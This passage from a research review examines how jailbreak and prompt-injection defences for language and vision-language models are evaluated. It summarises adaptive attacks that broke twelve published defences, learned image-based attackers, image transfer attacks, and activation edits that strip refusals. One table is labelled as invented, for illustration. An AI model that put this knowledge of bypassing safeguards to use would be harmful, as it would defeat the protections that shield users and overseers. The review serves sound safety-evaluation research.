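Other results suggest the opposite. In MMJailBench, typed instructions worked better than instructions placed in images. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), a multilingual test, reports that attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when the harmful content was in the text and 32.3% when it was in the image. This comparison isn't matched, because the text stated the harm outright and the images only implied it. Whether text or images are the weaker point depends on the model and on the kind of image.

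Language is a further complication. In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) had people translate 363 attack scenarios into Mexican Spanish. Each scenario was written both as text alone and as text with an image. Nine native speakers of each language rated the responses. The table shows how often a rater found a response at least mildly harmful.

| Model | English, text | English, with image | Spanish, text | Spanish, with image |
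|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.6% | 10.9% | 12.3% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 | 17.7% | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.0% |
| Pixtral Large | 55.4% | 45.5% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen Omni | 30.5% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 34.8% |

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish, so adjusting every model's English score by the same amount would not give the Spanish ranking. The effect of language also depended on the kind of attack. The odds that role-play would succeed were less than half as high in Spanish as in English, while attacks that paired a harmful image with an innocent caption were more successful in Spanish.

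Ford and colleagues think that alignment training, which relies heavily on English feedback, makes models especially sensitive to persuasion in English, while images work through a channel less tied to language. They may be right, but mismatched generalization would lead us to expect Spanish requests to succeed more often if safety training covers Spanish less well than English. For GPT-5 and Pixtral, they succeeded less often. Perhaps translation weakened the attacks.

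Different people judged each language, so the raters may also have caused the difference. The researchers reply that a more lenient panel would have shifted every model's results in the same direction. This rules out uniform leniency, but one panel could have been stricter about pictures and easier on role-play. Having bilingual raters score both sets would settle the question. Claude's rates barely changed across the four conditions, which is mild evidence that its refusals follow meaning, at least across these two languages.

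### When no gap appears

A gap that remains after the checks for misreading, general caution, scoring errors and altered meaning shows that safety training has not fully covered the weaker form. Training may still be able to cover it, and there is evidence that safety can spread to forms a model never saw. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence for text models that learns to select and rescale some attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another. When trained only on plainly worded harmful requests, the defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% when its training also included two families of jailbreak. It over-refused about 10% of the time in both cases.

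Variety in training probably helps as well. In *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025), a model trained on several kinds of jailbreak resisted two unfamiliar attacks better than one trained on a single collection, although it also had more training examples. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes training a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one, then testing it on separate collections, including one of jailbreak attempts that people had labelled. Separate collections are a better test than new requests in the format used in training.

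Finding no gap in refusal rates between forms is harder to interpret, because the result applies only to the forms tested. Chen, Dawoud and colleagues ran five published image attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using the same requests. Four attacks each succeeded no more than 3% of the time, but the fifth succeeded 32% of the time. A test limited to the first four would have missed that gap.

The bound for a run of failures can be used to estimate how many forms a tester needs to try. If a tester could draw *n* forms at random from all those the threat model allows, and none showed a gap, the tester could say with 95% confidence that the share of forms with a gap is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That bound is 45% for five forms and 26% for ten, and it takes 59 forms to get below 5%. Testing more requests in the same few forms does not lower the bound.

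Nobody can draw forms at random, since no list of them exists. Developers are most likely to have trained on the forms researchers publish, and an outside tester usually can't find out which forms a closed model's developer used. The safest choice is a form invented after the model's release, though it counts as held back only until the developer's next round of training.

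## Attacks that adapt to the target

A tester who tries a new form of request has to guess which form the model will handle badly. An attacker can improve on guessing by learning how the developer protected the model, watching how it responds and revising the attack. Security researchers therefore judge a defence by how well it withstands attackers who know how it works.

### Assuming that the attacker knows the defence

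The principle dates to 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, mostly for image classifiers. They allow a defender to keep something secret only if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't work it out by querying the system. A random number drawn afresh for each input qualifies. A developer can't easily replace the method it used to train a model, so by this standard it shouldn't rely on keeping that method secret.

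Carlini and colleagues also argue that withstanding attacks that don't adapt to the defence is necessary but far from sufficient. Researchers designed and tuned existing attacks against earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one simply because nobody has adjusted them. One reason is gradient masking, which hides weaknesses from gradient-based attacks, as k-Winners-Take-All did. Testers should work out why the defence might stop existing attacks and then design one that avoids the obstacle.

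The guide also requires an attack to stay within a defence's stated threat model to count as breaking that defence, though an attack outside the threat model may still be worth knowing about.

Several items on the guide's checklist apply to jailbreak tests. If a fixed attack often succeeds where the adaptive one fails, something is probably wrong with the adaptive attack. If doubling the number of search steps raises the success rate, the search stopped too early. A tester should also count a request as answered if any of the attacks succeeded on it. For example, if two attacks each succeed on a different 10 of 100 requests, reporting either one alone gives a success rate of 10%, but someone who can use both will succeed on 20%.

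### Twelve published defences

According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers who moved on to language models mostly dropped this practice. They tested defences on fixed collections of old attack prompts, or ran a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adapting it. The 14 researchers who made this criticism include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose own models depend on such defences. Others work at ETH Zurich and elsewhere. The paper is on the 2026 programme of USENIX Security, an academic conference.

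They took 12 published defences and attacked each with whichever methods seemed most likely to work. The methods fall into four classes, which all try inputs on the defended system, keep the promising ones and revise them:

- Gradient methods need access to the model's gradients. The researchers consider these methods unreliable for text and used them on only one defence.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress.
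- Search methods have a language model rewrite earlier attempts, here with a limit of 800 queries per scenario.
- People make their own attempts. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. The table shows the results of the automated adaptive attacks. Ten of the defences were tested against prompt injection (instructions planted in what the model reads) and two against jailbreaks.

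| Defence | Approach | Threat tested | Success of adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Prompt injection | Above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Jailbreak | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 96% |
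| Protect AI | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are defenses that make the user's real request stand out from the untrusted text around it. A benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defenses, but the search attack raised the rates above 95%.

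The defences based on training are the closest to what VLM developers do, since both train a model on examples of attacks. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore planted instructions. The reported success rate of attacks against it was 2%, but the search attack reached 96%. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model against jailbreaks, failed on every request in the test.

Nasr and colleagues point out that the same thing happened with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Generating fresh attacks against the model throughout its training did help, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

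The MELON result gives a rough idea of how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of how it works. Secrecy offered some protection here, but most attacks succeeded without that knowledge.

PIGuard held up best of the four filters, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

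The researchers deliberately left off the list defences in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Instructions planted in that material can't change the plan, so the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but leaving them out means the 12 results don't cover every possible defence.

### People and automated search

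People broke every challenge in the contest. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attack tried, people as a group succeeded on all 29, and the search succeeded on 69%. Since all 29 scenarios had a weakness, 69% also measures the attack power of the search, which missed almost a third of the known weaknesses even though it adapts to the target.

The comparison favours people because many of them worked on each scenario, while the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios alone. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two.

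Most individual submissions failed. In one challenge, only 0.2% of submissions succeeded against GPT-5 Mini defended by Prompt Sandwiching. A tester who reported only that rate would have called the system almost perfectly safe, even though contestants had broken it.

### A model that scored zero

Most of the 12 defences are added to a model, whereas the claim about safe alignment concerns the model's own training. Nasr and colleagues also ran the search attack on four models without added defences.

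| Model | Success of fixed attack | Success of search attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The attack tests used 80 scenarios. If all 80 attempts failed and were independent, the true success rate would be below about 3.7%, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the fixed attack, but the search succeeded 75% of the time against the same model.

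The researchers added seven of the defences to GPT-5 Mini, one at a time. The search attack scored between 47% and 81% against the resulting systems, but the fixed attack scored 0% against all of them, so a tester with only the fixed attack couldn't have told the best system from the worst.

The paper's headline jump from 1% to above 95% didn't happen on every model. The fixed attack already succeeded against Spotlighting 28% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama, so the fixed test had shown some of the weakness. On GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded against Spotlighting only 47% of the time. The researchers believe a larger budget would have raised GPT-5 Mini's figures, but they didn't test this.

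Ma and colleagues inferred from GPT-5.2's scores on existing jailbreaks that it would probably resist adaptive attacks too. GPT-5 Mini's results show that a model can score perfectly on a fixed attack and badly on an adaptive one. They don't show that the inference about GPT-5.2 was wrong, because GPT-5 Mini is a smaller, older model and was tested with prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

### A learned attacker that uses images

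The closest evidence for VLMs comes from *Fully Unleashing the Multimodal Attacker*, an August 2026 preprint from Alibaba and Zhejiang Gongshang University. Cui, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write jailbreaks that combine text with a generated image. They compared it with fixed attacks and with attacks revised for each request, using the 1,680 requests in the MM-SafetyBench benchmark. A round is one exchange between the attacker and the target.

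| Attack | Rounds per request | GPT-4o | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Seed 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own fixed attack | 1 | 10.1% | 3.7% | 9.5% |
| FigStep, another fixed attack | 1 | 14.4% | 14.4% | 22.5% |
| Attack revised for each request, weaker version | 4 | 54.2% | 48.0% | 55.8% |
| Attack revised for each request, stronger version | 3 | 61.9% | 56.7% | 62.9% |
| Learned attacker | 2 | 82.0% | 79.3% | 83.0% |

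The learned attacker succeeded against Gemini 3 Pro Preview on nearly four requests in five, whereas a tester who ran only the benchmark's own attack could have reported that the model was safe 96.3% of the time. Most of the increase in attack success came without training the attacker, because revising the attack for each request had already raised the success rate to 56.7%.

The preprint's abstract gives the learned attacker's success rates as 81.0% for GPT-4o, 78.9% for Gemini and 82.3% for Seed, which differ from the rates in its main table by about a percentage point or less. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but they don't affect its argument.

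The FigStep results are more worrying. GPT-4o and Gemini have the same score, to two decimal places, in all 13 categories of request. Two different models would almost never match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The 3.7% comes from a different row, but an error like this makes the rest of the table harder to trust.

GPT-4o was also both a target and the judge. When Cui and colleagues had Seed 2.0 rescore GPT-4o's responses, the learned attacker's success rate was 81.1%, so GPT-4o doesn't seem to have scored its own responses unusually leniently or harshly. They didn't report rescoring Gemini's responses, and Seed 2.0 was itself one of the targets.

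The judge flagged only 3.7% of Gemini's responses to the fixed attack, so it can hardly have wrongly flagged a larger share of the harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate could be higher with the learned attacker, because those responses may discuss a harmful subject at length without giving real help. The scoring rule makes a higher rate more likely, since a response could count as a success if it contained prohibited content but didn't fully answer the request. Human ratings of a sample would have shown how much this affected the results.

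The attacks also differed in budget, with one round for the fixed attack and two for the learned attacker. But even if a second round had doubled the fixed attack's successes on Gemini, its success rate would have been only about 7.4%. The attacks differed more in preparation. The main stage of the learned attacker's training involved 7,680 attempts on GPT-4o and took about 12 hours on 48 high-end processors.

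On MM-SafetyBench, the success rate on Gemini rose from 0% to 82% for illegal activity and from 2% to 84% for malware. So the benchmark's requests for things like financial or medical advice, where an answer may do little harm, don't explain the gap either.

The exact figure of 79% therefore deserves little confidence. But the gap between the fixed and adaptive attacks is about 75 points, and these faults would have to cause very large errors to explain it. The result is good evidence that the fixed attack missed many weaknesses in Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but weaker evidence of how often a determined attacker would get real help from it.

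### How large a budget to allow

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers have a great deal of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of processors can overcome it in a day.

Others object that real attackers have a limited number of attempts. They pay for queries, and a company may notice a long series of suspicious ones and close the account. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives these reasons for allowing every attack of the same type the same number of queries. A model that fails only after thousands of attempts may be safe enough for many purposes.

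The attacks on the 12 defences didn't always need many queries, however. When the search attack succeeded, its first success took a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. It usually made little further progress after 100 to 200 queries. The reinforcement-learning attacks needed more, with 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case.

Those medians leave out the scenarios where the search failed, so they make the hardest systems look easier to break than they were. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median is 73.5 queries, but the search failed in more than half of the scenarios even with 800 queries. The search attack on the filters also received each filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not get.

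A company's query limits don't fully control how many queries an attacker can make. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), which examines defences against training a copy of a model on its answers, notes that attackers can buy a higher tier of access or spread their queries over several accounts. In its tests, changing only the number of queries allowed could reduce the loss in the copy's accuracy from 40% to a few percent. Jailbreaks are a different problem, but attackers can get around query limits in the same ways.

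Attackers can also do most of their practice on another model. Cui and colleagues trained their attacker against GPT-4o and then used it on Gemini without further training. Gemini's developer would have seen only two rounds for each request and none of the thousands of practice attempts.

The objection does show that a success rate means little unless the attacker's budget is reported, and that breaking a system with unlimited attempts doesn't prove it is dangerous in ordinary use. The time and money needed to break a deployed system must be measured separately. But the objection doesn't justify fixed tests, which usually give the attacker one attempt and no chance to learn from it. Few threat models are that restrictive, and the one in the claim about VLMs allowed up to a thousand attempts.

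### Research defences and deployed models

Many of the 12 defences were research projects, and some were only an added instruction or a small classifier. Large developers can do more, so a 90% success rate against these defences isn't an estimate of the rate against the newest commercial models. However, Model Armor is a Google product, and the tests without an added defence included commercial models from Google and OpenAI.

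Newer models seem harder to attack. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published attackers trained by reinforcement learning found no successful attacks on frontier models. Such an attacker learns from its successes, so without any it stays about as weak as it was at the start. Its failure shows that the model resists a weak attacker, but a stronger one might still succeed.

*SIR* (2026) tested prompt injection on computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer for the user. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the agent's model, a fixed attack never succeeded. Attacks that only adapted to each task succeeded at most 14% of the time, and one that also learned from its past failures succeeded on 28% of tasks. These rates are far lower than those against the research defences, but testing with the fixed attack alone would have revealed no weakness.

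The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks varies by model. *CART* (2026) compared an adaptive search with a replay of its stored starting prompts. DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models were especially sensitive to the search, while Claude remained comparatively robust. Many of the failures were problems such as overconfidence and unsupported claims about sources, so the test provides little evidence about whether models help with harmful requests. Still, the results suggest that readers can't correct fixed-attack scores by adding the same number of points for every model.

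OpenAI has produced the most direct evidence about deployed models. Its attacker *GPT-Red*, which mostly does prompt injection, found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series with a limited number of queries. Unlike outside attackers, it often saw the probability the target assigned to each token of its response, and its training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest post-training runs. OpenAI tested its own models, which limits how far others can check the results, although a company has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of its products.

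OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. It had trained GPT-Red together with the models defending against it, so GPT-Red had to find new methods as the defenders improved. This is close to the kind of training that worked for image classifiers. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 its most robust model against prompt injection, but says robustness is "far from solved".

GPT-Red was used to train GPT-5.6. If it now fails against that model, the failure is weaker evidence of safe alignment than a failure by an equally strong attacker that was not used in the training. Carlini and colleagues warned in their 2019 guide against testing a model only with attacks used to train it.

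A developer can therefore reasonably say that its model is more robust than the 12 research defences, but it needs results from adaptive attacks on that model to show this.

### From text to images

Apart from the learned attacker that uses images, this evidence comes mostly from text, and much of it concerns prompt injection. Of the 12 defences, only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks. Both failed almost completely, but two research defences are a small sample.

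A successful adaptive attack on a VLM that uses only text still counts against the claim that the model is safely aligned, because VLMs accept typed requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini both accept images, and the search broke them with text alone. Letting the attacker use images as well can't weaken the best available attack, since the attacker can always leave the image out.

Text-only tests can't measure how many further weaknesses images expose. The preprint by Cui and colleagues is the main evidence on this for current frontier models. A more convincing test would run fixed and adaptive image attacks on the same requests with the same number of attempts, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

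## What access to the weights adds

An outsider testing a closed VLM can only send inputs and read the responses. A tester with the weights, such as the developer or anyone who downloads an open model, can also use gradients to optimise an image. They can record the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and edit them to see how the response changes. If they have a copy saved before safety training, they can run the same tests on both versions.

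### Images made for one model and tried on another

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues broke every open VLM they attacked, using images optimised with each target's own weights. Someone attacking a closed model has to make the image on an open model and hope that it transfers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues tested how often this works in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025). They used more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 new ones that they released. The models had different vision encoders, language models and training data.

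For each of 30 models, the researchers optimised an image to make harmful answers to many requests more likely. They repeated this with different starting images and sets of requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the answers were.

An image made to break one model always broke it within 500 steps of adjustment, but never broke another model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model. The researchers then made single images for groups of eight models. Each image broke all eight in about as many steps as one model needed, but it broke no model outside the group.

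They next looked for pairs of models similar enough for an image to transfer. The scores here are approximate.

| Target | Score without the attack | Score with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| The attacked model itself | 15–30% | 87.5% |
| Same starting point, extra training data | 15% | 40–60% |
| Same model after two more passes through its training data | 30% | 40% |
| Same parts, but connector trained alone first | Not given | No transfer |

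An attack image transferred strongly only when it was developed against eight close relatives of the target model at once. It then worked almost as well as a direct attack on the target, except on the model whose connector had first been trained on its own.

Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that an image may give the search too much freedom. There are about 10^1,900,000 possible 512-by-512 colour images, compared with roughly 10^100 of the short strings that GCG searches. They suggest that the search can easily find an image that exploits peculiarities of the attacked models, and that nothing steers it towards images that also work on other models.

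The paper concludes that VLMs may be more robust to transferred attacks than language models or image classifiers are. They can still be completely vulnerable to direct attacks, since the researchers could easily break any model in the study when they used its weights. Because the models were known to be vulnerable, the study also measures the power of transferred attacks, meaning how often they succeed against a vulnerable model. Except between closely related models, that power was about zero. If an attack has zero power, even a thousand failures would not change the odds that a model is robust.

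Schaeffer and colleagues leave open the possibility that transferable images exist. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated searches, and they note that a different method might have changed the result. They also found that direct attacks took about as many steps whether or not the language model had received safety training. But turning a language model into a VLM can undo some of that training, so we can't infer from this finding how a VLM trained to refuse harmful images would fare.

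### Two kinds of transfer to closed models

Papers from 2026 report more success in attacking closed models, but success can mean either making a model misdescribe an image or making it give harmful help.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested whether altered images could make models misdescribe them. They used open image-and-text encoders to make changes that people can hardly see, without querying the target models. Across ten commercial models, the altered images produced the attacker's chosen description 77.1% of the time on average, with rates of 77.2% for GPT-5.4, 81.6% for Claude 4.6 and 80.9% for Gemini 3.1. An earlier method using the same encoders succeeded only 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4. Having the models reason for longer did not reliably prevent the attack.

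The 77.1% is not a jailbreak rate. Describing a street as a market is a mistake about a picture, and it has little to do with whether a model would refuse a harmful request. The method still matters for safety, because Nie and colleagues also used it to get unsafe images past content moderation.

The figures for harmful help are much lower. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) used a small open model to make one image, then tried it on three small commercial models. They left the most harmful requests out of this test, partly so that the providers wouldn't block them.

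| Model | Harmful help, no attack | With the new image | With an image from an older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26.0% | 38.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28.0% | 42.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 32.3% | 11.5% |

The new image raised the average by 12 points. Judging by the percentages, each model was tested on only about 50 requests, so the rise on any one model could be chance, though a rise on all three is less likely to be. Part of the rise may also come from the wording that accompanied the image. When the researchers tested this on four open models with a more harmful set of requests, the wording alone raised the success rate from about 6% to about 25%, and adding the image raised it to 58%. They report no such test on the commercial models.

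The older method's image made all three commercial models less likely to help than they were with no attack. A tester who had only that image would have reported a success rate of 11.5% and might have credited the safety training, even though the same requests succeeded 20% of the time without the image.

Misdescription may transfer better because models trained to describe the same world must represent a market in similar ways, while the internal quirks that turn a refusal into an answer can differ from model to model. This is a guess, and the two studies used different models and different goals. But Nie and colleagues show that an image made using other models can strongly affect a closed model, so the failure of one transfer method can't be explained by closed models being immune to such images.

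### When the search signal is hidden

A developer can avoid the transfer problem by optimising images directly against its own model. If that attack also fails, the result is better evidence of alignment, but the failure may come from gradient masking, as it did with the k-Winners-Take-All defence. A gradient attack repeatedly uses the gradient to estimate which small change to the image would help. If the gradient is flat, noisy or misleading, the attack fails even though successful images exist.

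In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner listed five signs that this has happened to an image classifier:

1. An attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many.
2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
3. An attack that may change the image without limit still sometimes fails.
4. Random guessing finds successful images.
5. Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

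Each sign is suspicious because a working gradient attack should behave differently. For example, an attacker with the weights can do everything an attacker without them can, so a white-box attack should never do worse than a black-box one.

Researchers came to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound, although the paper that introduced the list had warned that it might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) reports a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection, which adds random noise inside a classifier. The defence's original evaluation had shown none of the five signs.

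In one of their tests, a standard gradient attack cut a classifier's accuracy to 50.9% without the noise and 60.6% with it, so the noise seemed to help. But the noise also changed the gradient at random on every run. When the researchers averaged the gradient over 25 runs, the randomness largely cancelled out and the defended classifier's accuracy fell to 44.5%, making it less robust than the undefended one. Every other version they tested showed the same reversal under the many-step attack.

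Popovic and colleagues cite the original evaluation to show that the checklist was passed, and they don't report rerunning all of the checks. Still, one counterexample is enough to show that passing the checklist can't rule out masking. They recommend adding attacks with averaged gradients to the list but acknowledge that this may not catch every case either.

The checklist is probably even weaker for VLMs, because its third sign doesn't apply to them. An attacker who can change a picture of a cat without limit can replace it with a picture of a dog, so a classifier must eventually change its answer. But there may be no picture that makes a VLM give harmful help, so if an unlimited attack fails, the cause could be either masking or real robustness. A developer would learn more by planting a weakness in the model and checking that the attack finds it, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with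 classifiers.

### Harm and refusal inside the model

When a VLM answers a harmful request that comes with an image, it may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and answered anyway. Developers would need to fix these faults differently, and they could use the model's activations to distinguish them.

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for the second explanation in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*. They gave three open VLMs openly harmful typed requests with images attached and recorded the activations at the last token of the input. From the middle layers onwards, a simple classifier could separate the activations almost without error into three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests the model refused, and harmful requests it answered. Many of the harmful answers also contained a safety warning.

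They then measured how far the image had moved the model from refusing to answering. Let **h** be the activations with the image and **h**′ the activations for the same text without it. Let **d** be a vector of length 1 pointing from the average refused request to the average answered one. The part of the image's effect that points towards answering is

*s* = (**h** − **h**′) · **d**

Dividing *s* by the length of **h** − **h**′ gives the share of the shift that lies along **d**. If adding an image moves the activations by 10 units, 3 of them along **d**, the share is 0.3. The share was typically above 0.3 when the model gave harmful help and below 0.1 for harmless requests.

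To test whether the shift causes the answer or only correlates with it, the researchers changed the activations directly. Pushing them along **d** turned 68% to 80% of LLaVA-1.5's refusals into harmful answers. Removing the shift cut the attack success rate in one test from 77.3% to 12.2%. The model's scores on two general benchmarks stayed the same, and its score on a third fell by half a point. This is good evidence that the direction helps control refusal in these models.

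The signal in the activations is weaker evidence that the models recognise harm in images. The typed requests were openly harmful, so the words alone could have produced it. Activations just before a response also reflect what the model is about to write, so we would expect them to differ between refused and answered requests whether or not the model has recognised any harm.

A second set of requests is more relevant here because the harmful content was in the image and the typed text was innocently worded. The direction found with openly harmful text still separated refusals from harmful answers fairly well. Removing the shift lowered the attack success rate from 67.7% to 3.6% on InternVL-Chat, but only from 67.0% to 35.3% on LLaVA-1.5. However, the images also contained written keywords, so some of the harmful content still reached the models as text.

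*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) describes a test in which VLMs captioned safe and unsafe pictures, with no harmful text. The researchers used text alone to find a direction associated with refusal, then shifted the models' activations along it during captioning. The models refused unsafe pictures more often, so a direction learned from text can make a model refuse an image. But shifting activations at the layers where this worked best could also make the model refuse safe pictures. Without the shift, activations for safe and unsafe pictures both lay towards the refusal side, and the two groups separated properly only after the researchers subtracted what the groups had in common.

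These models seem to have a refusal mechanism that both text and images can trigger, though text triggers it more reliably. This fits the strong effect of explicit wording that Xiao and colleagues measured. An image can also prevent a refusal that the text alone would have triggered. When Li and colleagues added a harmful image to openly harmful requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9%. In about half of the cases where the model switched from refusing to complying, its response mentioned the image before complying, so it had not simply overlooked the image.

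### What a refusing model still knows

Safety training could make a model refuse by removing dangerous knowledge or by leaving it in place and suppressing its use. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) looked for traces of this knowledge in three small text-only models.

Researchers chose questions that the models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation, and used jailbreaks to get numerical answers. They also gave each model a harmless sentence that only mentioned the occupation and recorded the activations. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of these activations, to predict the jailbroken answer. For Gemma 2 9B, the largest model, the correlation between predictions and answers was typically around 0.7 and sometimes exceeded 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The probes did worse on the two smaller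 models.

They also trained probes on the base versions of the models, before instruction tuning, which don't refuse. Some of these probes worked about as well on the tuned versions, which suggests that tuning left the information they detect in place. Others transferred badly, especially for political figures and invented names.

The "knowledge" here is a number that the model produces when jailbroken, and it may have no basis in fact. Probes also did better on activations from the jailbreak prompt itself, so the prompt may have led the models to make up some answers. Shrivastava and Holtzman tested stereotypes and statistics, which are very different from instructions for causing serious harm.

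If the result does extend to dangerous knowledge, a refusal, however firm, is no evidence of whether the model could help if an attack got past it. This isn't a failure of alignment in the sense used here, because a model trained to give safe partial answers has to be able to identify which details to leave out.

### Before and after safety training

The most direct test of whether safety training causes a model's behaviour is to run the same requests on the model before and after that training. Invented results show what it adds:

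| Test | Before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in clear images, harmful help given | 88% | 4% |
| Harmful requests in blurred images, harmful help given | 7% | 4% |
| Harmless requests in clear images, refused | 1% | 3% |

An outsider sees only the last column, where both attacks have a success rate of 4%. The middle column shows that safety training lowered the success rate on clear images by 84 percentage points. The attack on blurred images was already failing without safety training, so its 4% success rate is very weak evidence about the training's effect. The third row is a check that the model didn't reach 4% by refusing everything.

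The two versions should differ only in the safety training. When developers mix safety examples with other kinds of post-training, as they often do, a fair comparison needs a second copy trained on everything except the safety examples. Such versions exist inside companies. Anthropic's study of the jailbreak tax, for example, used a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training.

The comparison is less useful for measuring an attack's strength. A model without safety training will often answer a harmful request with no attack at all, so success against it shows that the model can read and answer the request but doesn't show whether the attack could get past safety training.

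It also can't show what the model learned from the training. Safety fine-tuning clearly caused LLaVA-1.5 to stop answering VLGuard's harmful requests, but part of what it learned was to react to words such as "what" and "share".

### An audit of two kinds of safety training

*Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026) combines a before-and-after comparison with changes to the activations. It studies compositional harm, where an image and a request are each harmless alone but dangerous together. In one example, a freezing user asks for the warmest place to put their hands, and the picture shows an open fire.

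They compared two ways of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B to handle such cases. The simpler one was ordinary fine-tuning on 1,400 examples they had generated with another model. The other, an existing method called Pragma-VL, has four stages, including reinforcement learning, and uses about 123,000 examples. The table gives the share of responses to compositional requests that a judge model marked as safe, and the share of separate harmless requests that Qwen refused.

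| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safe responses | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before the added training | 26.3% | 0.2% |
| Cheap training | 69.5% | 7.0% |
| Expensive training | 61.1% | 42.3% |

Both kinds of training clearly changed the behaviour. The one that needed fewer resources did better on both measures, but it had an advantage because it was designed for this one kind of harm. Lee, Shu and Xiong use the result to argue that you can't tell from a good benchmark score how deeply safety is built into a model.

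The researchers tried nine standard methods for finding a signal in the activations that marks a request as compositionally harmful. Several methods separated harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly in the test set. If refusal depended on such a signal, removing it should have stopped the model from refusing. With six of the methods, removing the signal lowered the cheaply trained model's safe rate by 2.5 to 11.7 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 10.5 points. The other three methods produced larger drops, but mostly by making the model write nonsense.

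A probe can find a signal that doesn't affect whether the model refuses. A developer may report, based on a probe, that its model "recognises" harmful images with 99% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the model will refuse them.

The researchers then chose directions by their effect on refusal rather than by how well they detected harm. Changing the activations along these directions lowered the cheaply trained model's safe rate to 18.7%, and over 99% of its output still made sense. It also made the model answer openly harmful typed requests, even though the researchers had found the directions using only compositional requests. This is further evidence that different kinds of harm lead to refusal through shared parts of the model.

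Lee, Shu and Xiong report that the cheaply trained model lost 64.7 points of safety and the expensively trained one 57.1, and they take this as a sign that the cheap training was shallower. Their figures don't really support this, because the cheaply trained model also started higher, and each model lost about 93% of its safety relative to its starting rate in the table. The figures are also inconsistent. If the cheaply trained model lost 64.7 points and ended at 18.7%, it must have started at 83.4%, but the paper gives 69.5% for the whole benchmark and 76.2% for the held-out half.

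They make a stronger case that safety in these models is easy to remove by changing their internals, though how easy depended on the training. Training the model to withstand changes to its activations reduced the loss of safety from 64.7 points to 22.4.

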